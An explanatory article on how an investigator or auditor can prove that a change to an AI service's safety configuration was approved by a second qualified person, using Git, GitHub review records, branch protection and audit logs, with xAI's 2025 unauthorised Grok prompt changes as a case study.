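# Proving That a Change to AI Safety Configuration Was Approved, Not Only Who Wrote It

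## What a change history records and what proof of approval requires

An AI service such as a chatbot consists of a trained model and the files and settings around it, which are called its AI configuration. The configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message), the thresholds of classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and the rules for handling flagged messages. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model. A safeguard change is an edit to the configuration that strengthens, weakens or removes a protection, and editing one line can do this for every user.

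Many organisations want a second person to approve a sensitive change before it takes effect. After an incident or during an audit, someone has to establish whether that happened, but the file history often shows only who wrote the change.

For example, a company runs a classifier that gives each output of its chatbot a harm score between 0 and 1, and blocks the output if the score reaches a threshold. Ana, an engineer, raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80, perhaps because users complain about false alarms. Under the new threshold, the service lets through an output that scores 0.65, which it used to block. Ana pushes her change (uploads it to the company's shared server) at 10:00, and her colleague Ben approves it at 10:05. The change merges into the main version of the files at 10:20 and is live at 10:40.

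### What Git stores

AI configuration is largely text, so a company can keep it in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use for source code. A set of files under Git's control is a repository, and each saved change to it is a commit. Git's own manual lists what every commit contains. Ana's would look roughly like this, with the hashes shortened and the times written out:

```
tree       9c1e07...
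parent     4b72d5...
author     Ana <ana@example.com>  09:58
committer  Ana <ana@example.com>  09:58

Raise blocking threshold from 0.50 to 0.80
```

The tree hash is a fingerprint of the complete contents of the repository at that moment, and changing one character in any file changes the hash. The parent is the ID of the previous commit. The author wrote the change, and the committer put it into the repository. They are usually the same person, but they can differ, such as when a maintainer applies a patch that someone else sent in. A branch, such as the main version of the files, is only a name that points to a commit, and it moves forward as people add new commits.

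The commit's ID is a hash of all these fields, so changing any of them creates a different commit with a different ID. Because the fields include the parent's ID, the newest commit's ID also fixes the whole chain of commits behind it. This makes Git very good evidence about content.

A Git history is much weaker evidence of who wrote or committed a change. Git takes the author's and committer's names and dates from settings on the user's own computer, and according to its manual, the name has no effect on authentication. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026), a study of 5.87 billion public commits, treats the author field as free text and a mere claim.

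### What a signature adds

A cryptographic signature proves part of that claim. Ana's software uses her private key to compute a signature over the commit object, and Git embeds the signature in the commit. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this tree, parent, set of names and dates, and message.

A valid signature does not prove that the key belongs to Ana. In the worked example in Git's manual, the checking software reports a "good signature" and then warns that there is no indication that the signature belongs to its supposed owner. Keys that identify a person are also rare in public code. Mockus found signatures on 17.59% of commits, but only 0.74% of authors had a personal signing key. GitHub uses a single key to sign commits that people make through its website, and that key covered about 30 million author names.

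Suppose, though, that Ana has done everything properly and the company can tie her key to her. Her authorship is then about as certain as Git can make it, but the signature still contains no information about Ben, because Ana signed before 10:00 and Ben looked at the change at 10:05. The signature also doesn't show that Ana herself approves of the content. In *The use or uselessness of signed commits*, the consultant Jesse Houwing lists things that GitHub's "Verified" badge on signed commits does not establish, including whether the signer inspected and approves of what the commit contains. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, the signature does not guarantee the author's consent when the author and committer are different people.

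### Where the approval is

Ben approves Ana's change on a forge, a platform such as GitHub, GitLab or Gerrit that hosts Git repositories and supports code review. Ana opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her change into a branch. Reviewers comment on it, and Ben records an approval, a statement by someone other than the author that the change may be merged. The company can set up branch protection, rules that prevent the forge from merging a change without such an approval.

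The aim of such rules is two-person control, in which no one can make a given change alone. The term is older than code forges, and it originally required more than a second person's name. NIST's *two-person control*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, requires at least two authorised people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. NIST's catalogue of security controls applies the idea to computer systems. Its text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires that two qualified people, who have the skill to judge whether a change is correct, approve and implement it.

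The forge normally keeps pull requests, approvals and branch protection rules in its own database, outside the Git repository. An outsider who receives a bare clone, that is, a copy of the repository's objects and branches and nothing else, gets this much of the morning's events:

| Time | Event | Trace in a bare clone |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Ana pushes her commit | The commit, with the time on Ana's computer when she made it, but not the time of the push |
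| 10:05 | Ben approves | None |
| 10:20 | The change merges | A merge commit with its own date, if the forge creates one; otherwise only the branch's new position |
| 10:40 | The change goes live | None |

Git records each movement of a branch in the reflog, but the reflog stays on the machine where the movement happened, and cloning the repository does not copy it. If Ben had pressed the merge button himself, the merge commit might name him as the person who merged, but a reader would still have to infer that he had read the change.

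Gerrit is a partial exception. A plugin described in Gerrit's *The refs/notes/review namespace* writes the reviewers' names and scores, the submitter and the time of submission into the repository. An ordinary clone omits these notes, so the recipient has to know they exist and fetch them separately. Gerrit also stores its working review data as Git commits, which preserves a history of each review. However, Gerrit's manual offers "no strict guarantees", because the server may rewrite those records.

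### "Reviewed-by" and other trailers

Someone can also add Ben's name by hand in a trailer, a line in a fixed form at the end of a commit message, such as "Reviewed-by: Ben". The practice comes largely from the Linux kernel, whose developers review patches by email. In *RFC*, a message to the kernel's mailing list, Corbet (2007) took up a proposal to document a patch's oversight in this way and observed that nobody had yet discussed what the tag meant. The kernel project has since defined it in its *Submitting patches* guide. A reviewer who offers the tag states that they carried out a technical review, told the submitter their concerns and were satisfied with the response, and believe the change is worthwhile and free of known serious problems.

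Under the Linux kernel's patch guide, the patch's author copies the "Reviewed-by" tag from the reviewer's email into the next version of the patch, and should remove it if the patch has since changed substantially. Git can append any trailer the committer types, without checking whether the named person agreed. If Ana writes "Reviewed-by: Ben" and signs the commit, her signature covers that line too, but it proves only that the holder of her key wrote the line, not that Ben reviewed the change. Kernel developers can look up Ben's own message in a public archive, but a company's repository may have no comparable record.

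Tools also add trailers, sometimes long after the commit. Because the message is part of the hashed object, adding a line means replacing the commit, and every commit built on it, with new ones. *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions* (Corbet, 2025) describes a 2025 incident in which the kernel developer Kees Cook used a tool that collects review tags from email replies and rewrites history to include them. He missed a warning that it was about to modify 39 commits. The result included altered copies of commits by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux and Git, which still named Torvalds as committer although he had not made them. Torvalds noticed, suspected malice and had Cook's account blocked, until Cook reproduced the error and the tool's maintainer said he was fully convinced that it was an accident. Torvalds (2025) wrote on the mailing list that the real danger was "lying about committer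 information". Cook's tool had recorded false committer information without anyone intending it, while adding review tags.

### The five facts

Proving that a second person approved Ana's change before it reached production requires showing five things: the author and the reviewer were different people, the reviewer was entitled to approve, the reviewer approved the same content that merged, the approval came at the right time, and the same content ran in production. Any one of these can be false while the other four are true. In all the variations that follow, Ana wrote and signed the commit and openly says so.

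*The author and the approver must be two different people.* The account that approved at 10:05 is a second login that Ana uses for administrative work, so the forge shows two names although only one person acted. Names and keys are both unreliable for counting people. Mockus examined 32,192 cases in which one key had signed for exactly two author names that an existing identity map treated as separate people. In 28% of them, other signs, such as a shared email name, pointed to one person using two names. The remaining 72% looked like two people sharing a key. Linking an account to a person therefore requires other evidence, such as the company's personnel and login records.

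Proof of approval must show that the reviewer was entitled to approve the change. Ben is a real colleague and his approval is honest, but it does not count because he works on billing, and company policy lets only the safety team approve changes to classifier thresholds. Proving that a reviewer was entitled requires the policy and the team's membership list as they stood at 10:05. A list printed six months later may include people who joined in between.

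The approval must cover the same content that merged. Suppose Ben approves a threshold of 0.80, but at 10:12 Ana adds a second commit to the pull request that sets it to 0.95, and that version merges at 10:20. Ben's approval is genuine, but it applies to a different change. If the tree Ben reviewed and the tree that merged have the same hash, their contents are identical, even if the forge rewrote the commit during the merge and gave it a new ID. Different tree hashes don't prove that the threshold changed. If a colleague had merged an unrelated file at 10:15, the tree hash would differ even though Ana's line was untouched, and an auditor would have to compare the threshold file itself, for which Git keeps a separate hash.

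*The right order in time.* Ben is in a meeting and doesn't approve the change until 11:30, fifty minutes after it went live. By the evening the pull request shows a merged change and an approval, and a reader who doesn't compare the times won't notice the problem. The dates inside the commit cannot prove the order, since they come from Ana's computer and she can change them. Proving it requires a clock that neither Ana nor Ben controls. Whether an approval came in time also depends on the deadline. An approval at 10:30 would break a rule that requires review before merging, but it would still come before the change reached production.

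Proof of approval must also show that production ran the approved content. Suppose everything goes correctly until 10:20, but at 10:40 the servers load a threshold of 0.90 because an operator has overridden the value in a control panel. The repository and the pull request are both correct, but they don't record what the servers ran, so this part of the proof depends on the deployment system having logged what it loaded.

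### Two people who might ask

How hard all this is to prove depends on who is asking. An investigator writing a postmortem, the internal account of an incident, works inside the company, so she can query the forge's database, compare the login records of two accounts, look up what the servers loaded at 10:40, and ask Ben. She will mainly have trouble where nobody kept the evidence.

An outside auditor sees what the company supplies. With a clone of the repository, he can verify Ana's signature but will find no record of Ben. An export of the pull request includes Ben's name, but the company produced that file. Financial auditors have long had rules for this situation. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of US public companies, and its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone. An auditor who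 relies on information the company produced has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. He can't conclude that a control works just by asking the staff.

No such rules bind auditors of AI companies in general. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for these audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and they regard the lowest as the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months, take the company's statements "largely at face value" and would not detect a gap between documents and actual practice. At the second level, they inspect release checklists and decision records themselves, but still assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the highest level includes both tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure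 and the right to inspect deployment configurations, and Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible when they wrote. An investigator could confirm in an afternoon whether Ben approved the change, by checking the database and talking to him, while an auditor at the lowest level might have only the company's word that he did.

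## The Grok prompt changes of 2025, where approval was missing

In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI twice attributed bad behaviour by its chatbot Grok to a system prompt change that had not been properly approved. In both cases, nearly all the public evidence about approval comes from xAI's own statements.

### February: "without asking anyone"

In February 2025, X users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said on X that an employee had pushed the change, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI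 reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

If Babuschkin was right, no second person approved the change, and the other four facts don't apply. But he didn't say whether xAI required review at the time, so his words fit equally well with an employee who skipped a mandatory review and one who never had to ask for it. The source is also fragile, because one of Babuschkin's posts about the incident was gone from X by July, according to Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, which relied on a screenshot.

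Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should", and said he was glad xAI kept its prompts open. Users did catch the problem, but only after the change went live.

### May: "circumvented"

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies to unrelated questions. Fortune (2025) reported that users who asked about sports, software or pictures of scenery got a brief answer followed by comments about South Africa. The replies stopped within hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted a statement on X late on 15 May.

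VentureBeat printed the statement in full. xAI wrote that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X, and that its existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Set against what an investigator would need, the statement contains this much:

| Evidence | What xAI released |
|---|---|
| Time of the change | "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on 14 May |
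| Content | That it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic; not the wording |
| The commit | Nothing |
| Who made the change | Nothing |
| The review record | Nothing |
| The rule in force | That a review process for prompt changes existed; not what it required or which files it covered |
| Remedies | Publishing the prompts on GitHub, "additional checks and measures" against unreviewed changes by employees, and a monitoring team working around the clock |

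Even the time xAI gave is ambiguous. In Ana's example, the push, the approval, the merge and the start of live use all have different times, and xAI didn't say which of these happened at 3:15. California was also on daylight time in May, so 3:15 AM Pacific Standard Time is strictly 4:15 AM there, although Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* took it as 3:15 local time. A one-hour error could make an approval given before a merge appear to have come after it, or the reverse.

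xAI never directly wrote that an employee made the change, as Gizmodo noticed, though its promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review implies it. Grok itself told a user that "some rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's account of its own company's affairs is not evidence. Gizmodo suspected Musk and conceded that it had no proof. For the question of approval, the person's rank matters less than one might expect: an owner who changes a prompt alone has broken two-person control just as an engineer has.

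Without the wording, outsiders also couldn't tell how much of Grok's behavior the change affected. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and four days later xAI still hadn't clarified whether the same change was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A version of the altered prompt that Grok produced for the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci did circulate, but Platformer warned against trusting it because chatbots make things up.

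xAI had ordinary reasons not to name an employee in public, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it didn't disclose what happened to the personnel involved. It could have withheld the name and still published the altered text, the review rule, and whether the change had an approval on record.

### Four explanations and the records that would test them

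The word "circumvented" could describe at least four different events. Each would have left records in a different place inside xAI, if the company kept them.

*The review rule didn't cover the route the change took.* A forge enforces branch protection on particular branches of particular repositories. A company might require review for its main chatbot's prompt while the prompt for a reply bot is in a repository that nobody added to the rule. To test this explanation, an investigator needs the protection settings from early on 14 May and the name of the branch where the commit landed. If the settings required a review on that branch, the explanation is wrong. Settings exported a week later would prove little, because xAI had by then promised to tighten its checks.

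*Someone with special rights overrode the rule.* Forges commonly let some administrators bypass the required review and merge in an emergency. The forge's log of bypass events is the evidence for this, and it should identify the account and the time. The investigator also needs the log of changes to the rule itself, because a merge made while the rule is switched off doesn't break it and may not count as a bypass. Ruling out a bypass is harder than confirming one, because the absence of an entry is evidence only if the log covers the whole period and the people under suspicion could not alter it.

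A second person may also have approved the change, either carelessly or knowing what it was. The pull request would show the reviewer's account, the time of the approval and the version it applied to. If there is no pull request, or it has no approval, nobody approved the change through the forge's review process. If there is an approval, the investigator still has to check that the author's and reviewer's accounts belong to different people. The forge doesn't record whether the reviewer was careless or complicit. The time between request and approval and the messages between the two people may give a hint, but someone has to ask them.

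xAI's wording leans against an approving colleague. If a colleague waved the change through, the company's process was followed, only badly, and a promise that employees can't modify the prompt "without review" would not fix the problem. This is thin evidence, though. xAI wrote the statement within two days of the incident, and it could fairly describe two employees acting together as having circumvented its process.

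*The edit happened outside the repository.* An operator may have changed the live prompt in a database or a control panel, as in the variation where Ana's servers loaded a threshold of 0.90. The evidence would be the change log of that database or panel and a deployment log that identifies the exact prompt the servers loaded, for instance by its hash. If that prompt matches no version in the repository, the edit happened elsewhere. If it matches a commit, the investigator has to find out how the commit got in. A deployment gate is meant to stop edits made outside the repository from taking effect, by refusing to run configuration without evidence of review.

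It makes sense to begin with what the servers loaded, because that determines whether the forge's records are relevant to the incident. The same test applies to Babuschkin's account of the February change. If the employee really asked nobody, no colleague approved the change, but the other three explanations all remain possible.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A stricter review rule in the repository does nothing about edits made in a control panel, and little about administrators who may override it. xAI promised "additional checks and measures" without describing them. On 21 July 2025, sixteen members of Congress wrote to Musk to ask which checks xAI had put in place after May, and whether the update of 14 May had followed a different process from the usual one. Senator Hickenlooper's office published the letter as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).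 Answers to those two questions would have left far fewer plausible explanations. The letter set a deadline of 11 August, but no reply from xAI appears to be public. About a year after the incident, PC Gamer covered the risks that SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, had listed for its share offering, and described the May change in the same phrases as xAI's original statement.

### What outsiders can learn from the published prompts

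Publishing the prompts was the only remedy that outsiders could inspect for themselves, and it let them see what the prompts said and how they changed. On the first day, Newsday could quote the instruction "You are extremely skeptical" from GitHub. In July 2025, after an update, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that people who looked at the repository saw that xAI had then deleted a recently added line. The line had told Grok that its answers should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated.

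Nobody could tell from the public repository who had approved adding or removing the line. The repository is a copy, and in July Willison described xAI's process for updating it as manual and urged the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. With manual copying, changing the prompt and publishing it are separate acts, perhaps by different people on different days, and the public commit records only the publishing. Any approval of the original change stays in xAI's internal systems, and an approval in the public repository would show only that a colleague had agreed to publish the text.

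xAI said that the public would be able to "review" every prompt change. In this sense reviewing means reading a change and commenting on it, possibly after it has taken effect, whereas the code review that failed in May was supposed to happen beforehand and be able to stop it. People did take up the invitation. In autumn 2025 xAI's GitHub page listed 46 open issues and 25 open pull requests for the prompts. None of this amounts to approval by someone entitled to give it.

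The public copy is also weak evidence of what ran in production. xAI blamed the July incident on prompt text that included a line about not being afraid "to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text, which had been live by xAI's own account, did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts, where the public was supposed to review it.

Companies can also steer a chatbot without changing its prompt. The Decoder reported that in tests from April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, though it had done so before. xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder took this as a sign that xAI might be using other controls, such as training the model further. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone called for openness about those controls as well.

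xAI later seems to have published prompt changes less often. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated summary of the repository, listed the last commit as six months old. xAI had released two new versions of Grok that year. Either the new versions required no changes to the published prompts, or the published prompts were out of date, and an outsider can't tell which.

Even so, xAI was more open than most of its competitors. Of the eight companies covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their main chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Anthropic also keeps a public log of changes to the prompts for its Claude apps, though the published text omits descriptions of the model's tools. The institute's yardstick is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose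 AI, under which signatories provide the system prompt in a report on each model. The quoted measure covers what the model is told to do and how it should rank conflicting instructions, but does not require a record of who approved the prompt.

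## What GitHub records when a pull request is approved

xAI has not published its internal review records, but GitHub documents the contents of its own review records field by field. Suppose Ana's company keeps its threshold file in a private repository on GitHub and the morning goes as planned: Ana pushes at 10:00, Ben approves at 10:05, the change merges at 10:20 and is live at 10:40.

### Ben's approval

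When Ben submits his review, GitHub stores it as an object in its database. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, a guide for programs that read or write reviews, lists the fields. Ben's review would look roughly like this, with the hash shortened and the time simplified:

```
user          ben
state         APPROVED
submitted_at  10:05
commit_id     d20c9f...
body          Fewer false alarms. Looks good.
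```

Ben's account created this object, which makes it better evidence than a "Reviewed-by" line that Ana could type herself. A reviewer can supply a verdict, comments and a commit ID, but GitHub adds the time, which makes it more reliable than the dates in a commit. The commit ID ties the approval to exact content, because it fixes the tree hash and therefore the threshold of 0.80.

But the commit ID doesn't prove that Ben read that version. If a program submits a review without naming a commit, GitHub fills in the newest one in the pull request. If Ana had pushed again while Ben was still writing his review, his approval could be recorded against a version he never saw. An approval that arrives seconds after a push is a reason to ask the reviewer which version he read.

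GitHub doesn't let anyone delete a submitted review through this interface, but it allows later edits to the text. If Ben had written "fine, as long as we test it on self-harm prompts first", that condition would be weaker evidence than his verdict, because the text could have been edited afterward. According to GitHub's *Dismissing a pull request review*, administrators and people with write access can also cancel an approval by dismissing the review, which turns it into a comment. They have to give a reason, which stays in the pull request's conversation.

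These records identify accounts, but proof of approval needs two people. GitHub doesn't let the account that opened a pull request approve it, but Ana could approve her own change from the second account she uses for administrative work. GitHub's audit log, which lists who did what in an organisation, can help detect this. According to GitHub, an entry can include the user's identity in the company's single sign-on system, the country and, optionally, the IP address. If both accounts are linked to Ana's employee identity, the investigator can see from the log that they belong to the same person. If the company never connected GitHub to its sign-on system, the investigator has to match accounts to employees some other way.

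Since September 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, has been able to submit an approval that counts toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in preview, and companies have to turn it on. An approval from Copilot would satisfy a rule that requires one approval, but it would not give the company two-person control. The audit log's entry for a submitted review has a field for whether the actor was an AI agent, so an investigator can look for such approvals without relying on account names.

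### Settings that decide whether an approval counts

At 10:20 someone presses the merge button, and GitHub checks the pull request against the rules for the main branch. A company can set these rules up as branch protection rules or as rulesets, a newer system that GitHub recommends. Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time, and GitHub's *About protected branches* says it can be difficult to know which one applies when several match. An investigator has to find out which rule applied before she can say what the company required of Ana.

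The basic setting is the number of approvals required to merge a pull request. GitHub counts only approvals from people with write access to the repository. A ruleset can also require a pull request without requiring any approval, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. A company can therefore truthfully say that every change to its classifier thresholds goes through a pull request, even if only the author has looked at some of those changes.

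Write access is also weak evidence that a reviewer was entitled to approve a change. If Ben works on billing but can write to the repository, his approval counts. To prevent this, the company can name the safety team as code owner of the threshold file and require a code owner's review. GitHub then blocks the merge until an owner approves. If the file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. With rulesets, the company can make up to 15 teams responsible for different files and require between zero and ten approvals from each team. If it requires zero, GitHub only notifies the team. GitHub reads the list of files in order, and a later line can exclude a file that an earlier one included, so an investigator has to read the whole list before concluding that it covered the thresholds.

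These settings are better evidence that Ben was entitled to approve the change than a membership list printed six months later, because GitHub applies them when the change is merged. But the review object doesn't include Ben's team. The successful merge is evidence of his entitlement only if the investigator shows that the rule was active at 10:20 and that nobody bypassed it.

Two settings concern changes made after an approval. One, which is optional, dismisses stale approvals. When Ben approves, GitHub stores the diff, the set of lines that the pull request adds and removes. If Ana then adds a commit at 10:12 that raises the threshold to 0.95, the diff changes, so GitHub dismisses Ben's approval and someone has to approve again. Without this setting, the 0.95 threshold can be merged into the main branch even though Ben approved 0.80. The investigator can still detect the mismatch afterwards,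 because Ben's review records commit `d20c9f` and the pull request ends with a different one.

GitHub compares diffs, not tree hashes, so Ben's approval should normally remain valid after a colleague merges an unrelated change. However, GitHub does dismiss approvals when the common starting point of the two branches moves and brings in new changes.

The other option requires the most recent push to be approved by someone other than the person who pushed it. Suppose Ben corrects the number in Ana's branch and then approves the pull request. Two accounts appear on the pull request because Ana opened it, but nobody else has checked Ben's correction. With this setting, GitHub would wait for another reviewer. GitHub describes the option as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviews, since earlier approvals stay in place. It considers dismissing stale approvals safer for teams that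 worry about unapproved content in an approved pull request. GitHub's list of audit events also includes a setting that ignores approvals from anyone who contributed to the pull request.

It matters who can dismiss reviews because a review can be an objection. Suppose Carla from the safety team requests changes at 10:08 because 0.80 lets too much through. Her review blocks the merge, but by default anyone with write access can dismiss it if she is unavailable. The pull request would then merge with Ben's approval, and a report that lists only approvals would omit the objection from the only person qualified to judge the change. Companies could already limit dismissals under branch protection, and GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* added the same limit to rulesets in July 2026.

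### Bypasses and the traces they leave

By default, these branch protection settings don't apply to repository administrators or to people in custom roles with permission to bypass them. The company can remove this exemption by turning on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". Otherwise, if Ana is an administrator, she can merge her change alone even though the settings page lists one required approval. A screenshot of that page is therefore poor evidence unless it also shows the bypass setting.

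Rulesets instead have an explicit bypass list, which can contain roles, teams, apps and, since May 2026, individual users (GitHub, 2026). Listing individuals makes an investigator's work a little easier, because when the list names a team, she has to find out who belonged to it on the day.

When an administrator overrides branch protection, GitHub records a separate entry in the audit log. The entry includes the account, the time, the branch, the commits before and after, and codes for the requirements the administrator overrode. If branch protection covered xAI's prompts on 14 May 2025, such an entry could have confirmed or weakened the explanation that someone with special rights overrode it.

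GitHub also keeps the result of the rule check. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rule suites*, each result includes the account, the branch, the commits before and after the push, the time of the push, the outcome for each rule, and an overall outcome of pass, fail or bypass. For Ana's merge, the investigator would look for a pass at 10:20 and open it to see which rules GitHub had checked. A pass means only that the change satisfied the rules in force. Companies can also run a ruleset in a trial mode that reports violations without blocking changes, and one sample entry in GitHub's guide has the overall result "pass" even though the trial evaluation failed.

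GitHub (2026) made a dashboard generally available in August that counts passes, failures and bypasses across a company's repositories and ranks the repositories by bypasses. The company can export the figures for its records. A company with 3 bypasses in 4,000 merges can investigate each one, but a company with 900 isn't really enforcing its rule.

GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced an "exempt" status for trusted automation that makes many changes. An ordinary bypass requires a deliberate action and "generates prominent audit signals", whereas an exemption "silently skips enforcement". A count of zero bypasses is therefore weak evidence that the rules were enforced until the investigator knows which accounts were exempt. This matters particularly for AI configuration if a bot copies prompts or thresholds into the repository, because the person who chose the new value may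 never appear in a pull request.

### The merged commit and GitHub's signature

The commits that end up in the main branch depend on how the company merges. GitHub's default method keeps Ana's commits unchanged, so her signature remains valid, and adds a merge commit that joins them to the main branch.

Many teams prefer a squash merge, which combines all the commits of a pull request into one new commit. If Ana made one commit for 0.80 and another for 0.95, the main branch gets a single commit with 0.95. GitHub warns that the team loses information about when someone made specific changes and who wrote them. The new commit has a new ID, so Ana's signature no longer applies, and GitHub signs the commit with its own key.

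A rebase merge keeps the commits separate but recreates each one with a new ID and new committer information. GitHub doesn't sign the new commits because it didn't create their content and has no access to the committer's private key.

A signature on a squash merge doesn't show that the commits in the pull request were signed. *(Un)signed commits*, a post by Mergify, a company that sells merge automation, describes how a branch requiring signed commits would accept a pull request full of unsigned ones if it was squash merged. Mergify's engineers reported this as a security flaw. GitHub replied that the squash produced a single commit signed with GitHub's own key, and that it didn't treat such commits as "somehow 'less' verified" than ones signed with a user's key. According to GitHub's current documentation, if a branch requires signatures, only the author of a pull request can squash and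 merge it into that branch on GitHub.

GitHub signs edits made on its website with the same key, so if the main branch were unprotected, Ana could change the threshold in her browser and get a valid GitHub signature without Ben knowing. The signature proves that GitHub created the commit, but evidence of Ben's approval has to come from the review object.

The investigator connects the approval to a squashed commit by comparing the squashed commit's contents with those of `d20c9f`, the commit named in Ben's review. A clone of the main branch contains only the squashed commit, so she needs the pull request to find `d20c9f`.

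When someone pushes a signed commit and GitHub verifies the signature, GitHub stores a timestamped record of the verification. The timestamp partly fills a gap in the bare clone. Nobody can edit the record, and it persists even if the company later revokes the key or the employee leaves. For Ana's signed commit, the timestamp would be about 10:00, when she pushed. It is best read as the latest time the commit could have been pushed, because commits that predate the feature get a record only when GitHub next verifies them.

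None of these records extends to 10:40. GitHub can require a successful deployment to a test environment before a merge, but that does not show what the production servers loaded afterwards.

### Finding out which rule applied on the day

The settings page shows the current rule, and the repository's history doesn't contain earlier versions. To learn what the rule was at 10:20 on the day of the merge, the investigator has to work backwards through the logged changes.

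Suppose the rule now requires two approvals. If the log contains no change to the rule since Ana's merge, two were required then, and Ben's approval alone was not enough. If someone changed the number a week after the merge, the investigator needs the old value. The fields that GitHub lists for this event include only one count, not the previous one, so she may have to find the preceding change, which could be years old.

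Other entries are more informative. When someone changes whether reviews are mandatory, the log records the level as 0 (off), 1 (required for everyone except administrators) or 2 (required for everyone). It also records when someone turns on the dismissal of stale approvals, requires code owner review or removes protection from a branch. These entries matter most if the review requirement was off for a few minutes around the merge, because the current settings would look correct and the log would contain no override.

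GitHub's Enterprise customers have a more convenient source for rulesets. GitHub's *Need to roll back a change to a ruleset?* (2023) introduced a history of who changed a ruleset, when and how. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*, this history covers the last 180 days, and administrators can download earlier versions as files. The files leave out the bypass list, so an auditor who receives one can see what the ruleset required but not who was allowed to bypass it.

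### After 30 days and after a year

The audit log keeps most events for 180 days, but Git events, such as pushes and clones, for only seven. It displays the past three months by default, so someone looking for an event from four months ago has to enter a date range and may otherwise think it is missing. If the company exported nothing, an investigator who arrives later would find this:

| Evidence | After 30 days | After a year |
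|---|---|---|
| Ben's review, with its time and commit | Available | Available; GitHub's guide gives no expiry date |
| The merged commit and any signature on it | Available | Available |
| The time GitHub verified Ana's signature | Available | Available |
| Log entries for the review, the merge, overrides and changes to branch protection | Available | Gone |
| Git events in the audit log | Gone | Gone |
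| Ruleset changes from around the time of the merge | Available to Enterprise customers | Gone |
| Result of the rule check at the merge | At the edge of the API's longest search period, one month | Outside that period |

After 30 days the investigator can still establish almost everything that happened on GitHub. She should start with the result of the rule check, because it will soon be too old to appear in a search. GitHub's guide doesn't specify how long the result is kept, and someone who already has its ID may be able to retrieve it later.

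After a year, she can still show that Ben's account approved commit `d20c9f` at 10:05 and compare that commit with what was merged. She no longer has the log entries that tied each account to an employee, or the evidence that the rule required approval from someone on the safety team. If the change was honest and properly approved, the remaining records will often be enough to prove approval.

Once these entries expire, it is much harder to tell whether a merge went through without approval because someone overrode the review rule or because someone had switched it off. The pull request still shows only that there was no review. xAI hasn't said which code-hosting service holds its internal prompts. If it was GitHub with these retention periods, the entries for 14 May 2025 expired around 10 November unless xAI had exported them. The members of Congress who wrote to Musk in July set a deadline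 that fell well before then.

The same limit affects routine audits, since an auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous year finds no log entries from before early July. GitHub added reviews and merges to the log in April 2021 (*Pull request events now included in the audit log*, 2021), so even a company that has exported every entry since it joined GitHub has no record of these events from before then.

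GitHub lets companies export the log or stream it to another system, and any company that may have to account for a safeguard change should do so. The company then holds the long-term record, and the auditor has to test whether the copy is complete. The fields GitHub lists for the log entry on Ben's review include his account, the time, and the IDs of the pull request and the review, but not his verdict or the commit he reviewed. A company that keeps only the log can prove years later that Ben submitted a review at 10:05, but not that he approved the change, so it should save the review objects as well.

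### How far to trust the forge

GitLab also keeps approvals in the server's database. Its compliance reports can flag changes that were approved by their own author or merged with fewer than two approvals. With these reports, an auditor has less searching to do but still has to rely on the server's records. Gerrit used to keep review votes in a separate database and now stores them in Git, but the server can still rewrite them.

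The best reason to rely on GitHub's record is that GitHub is a separate company with no interest in whether Ben approved Ana's change. Neither Ana nor Ben can choose the time on a review, and their employer can't add a backdated approval through the documented interface. Financial auditors already prefer evidence from knowledgeable independent sources. Every company that reviews its changes on GitHub also has this record at no extra cost.

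An auditor gets the full benefit only if he checks GitHub himself. With read access to the repository, he can retrieve Ben's review and see the active rulesets without relying on an export from the company. He needs more cooperation to get the evidence about bypasses, because the rule checks require administrative read access and the enterprise's owners control the enterprise audit log. The argument from independence also fails for companies that run GitHub Enterprise Server on their own machines, because they operate the database.

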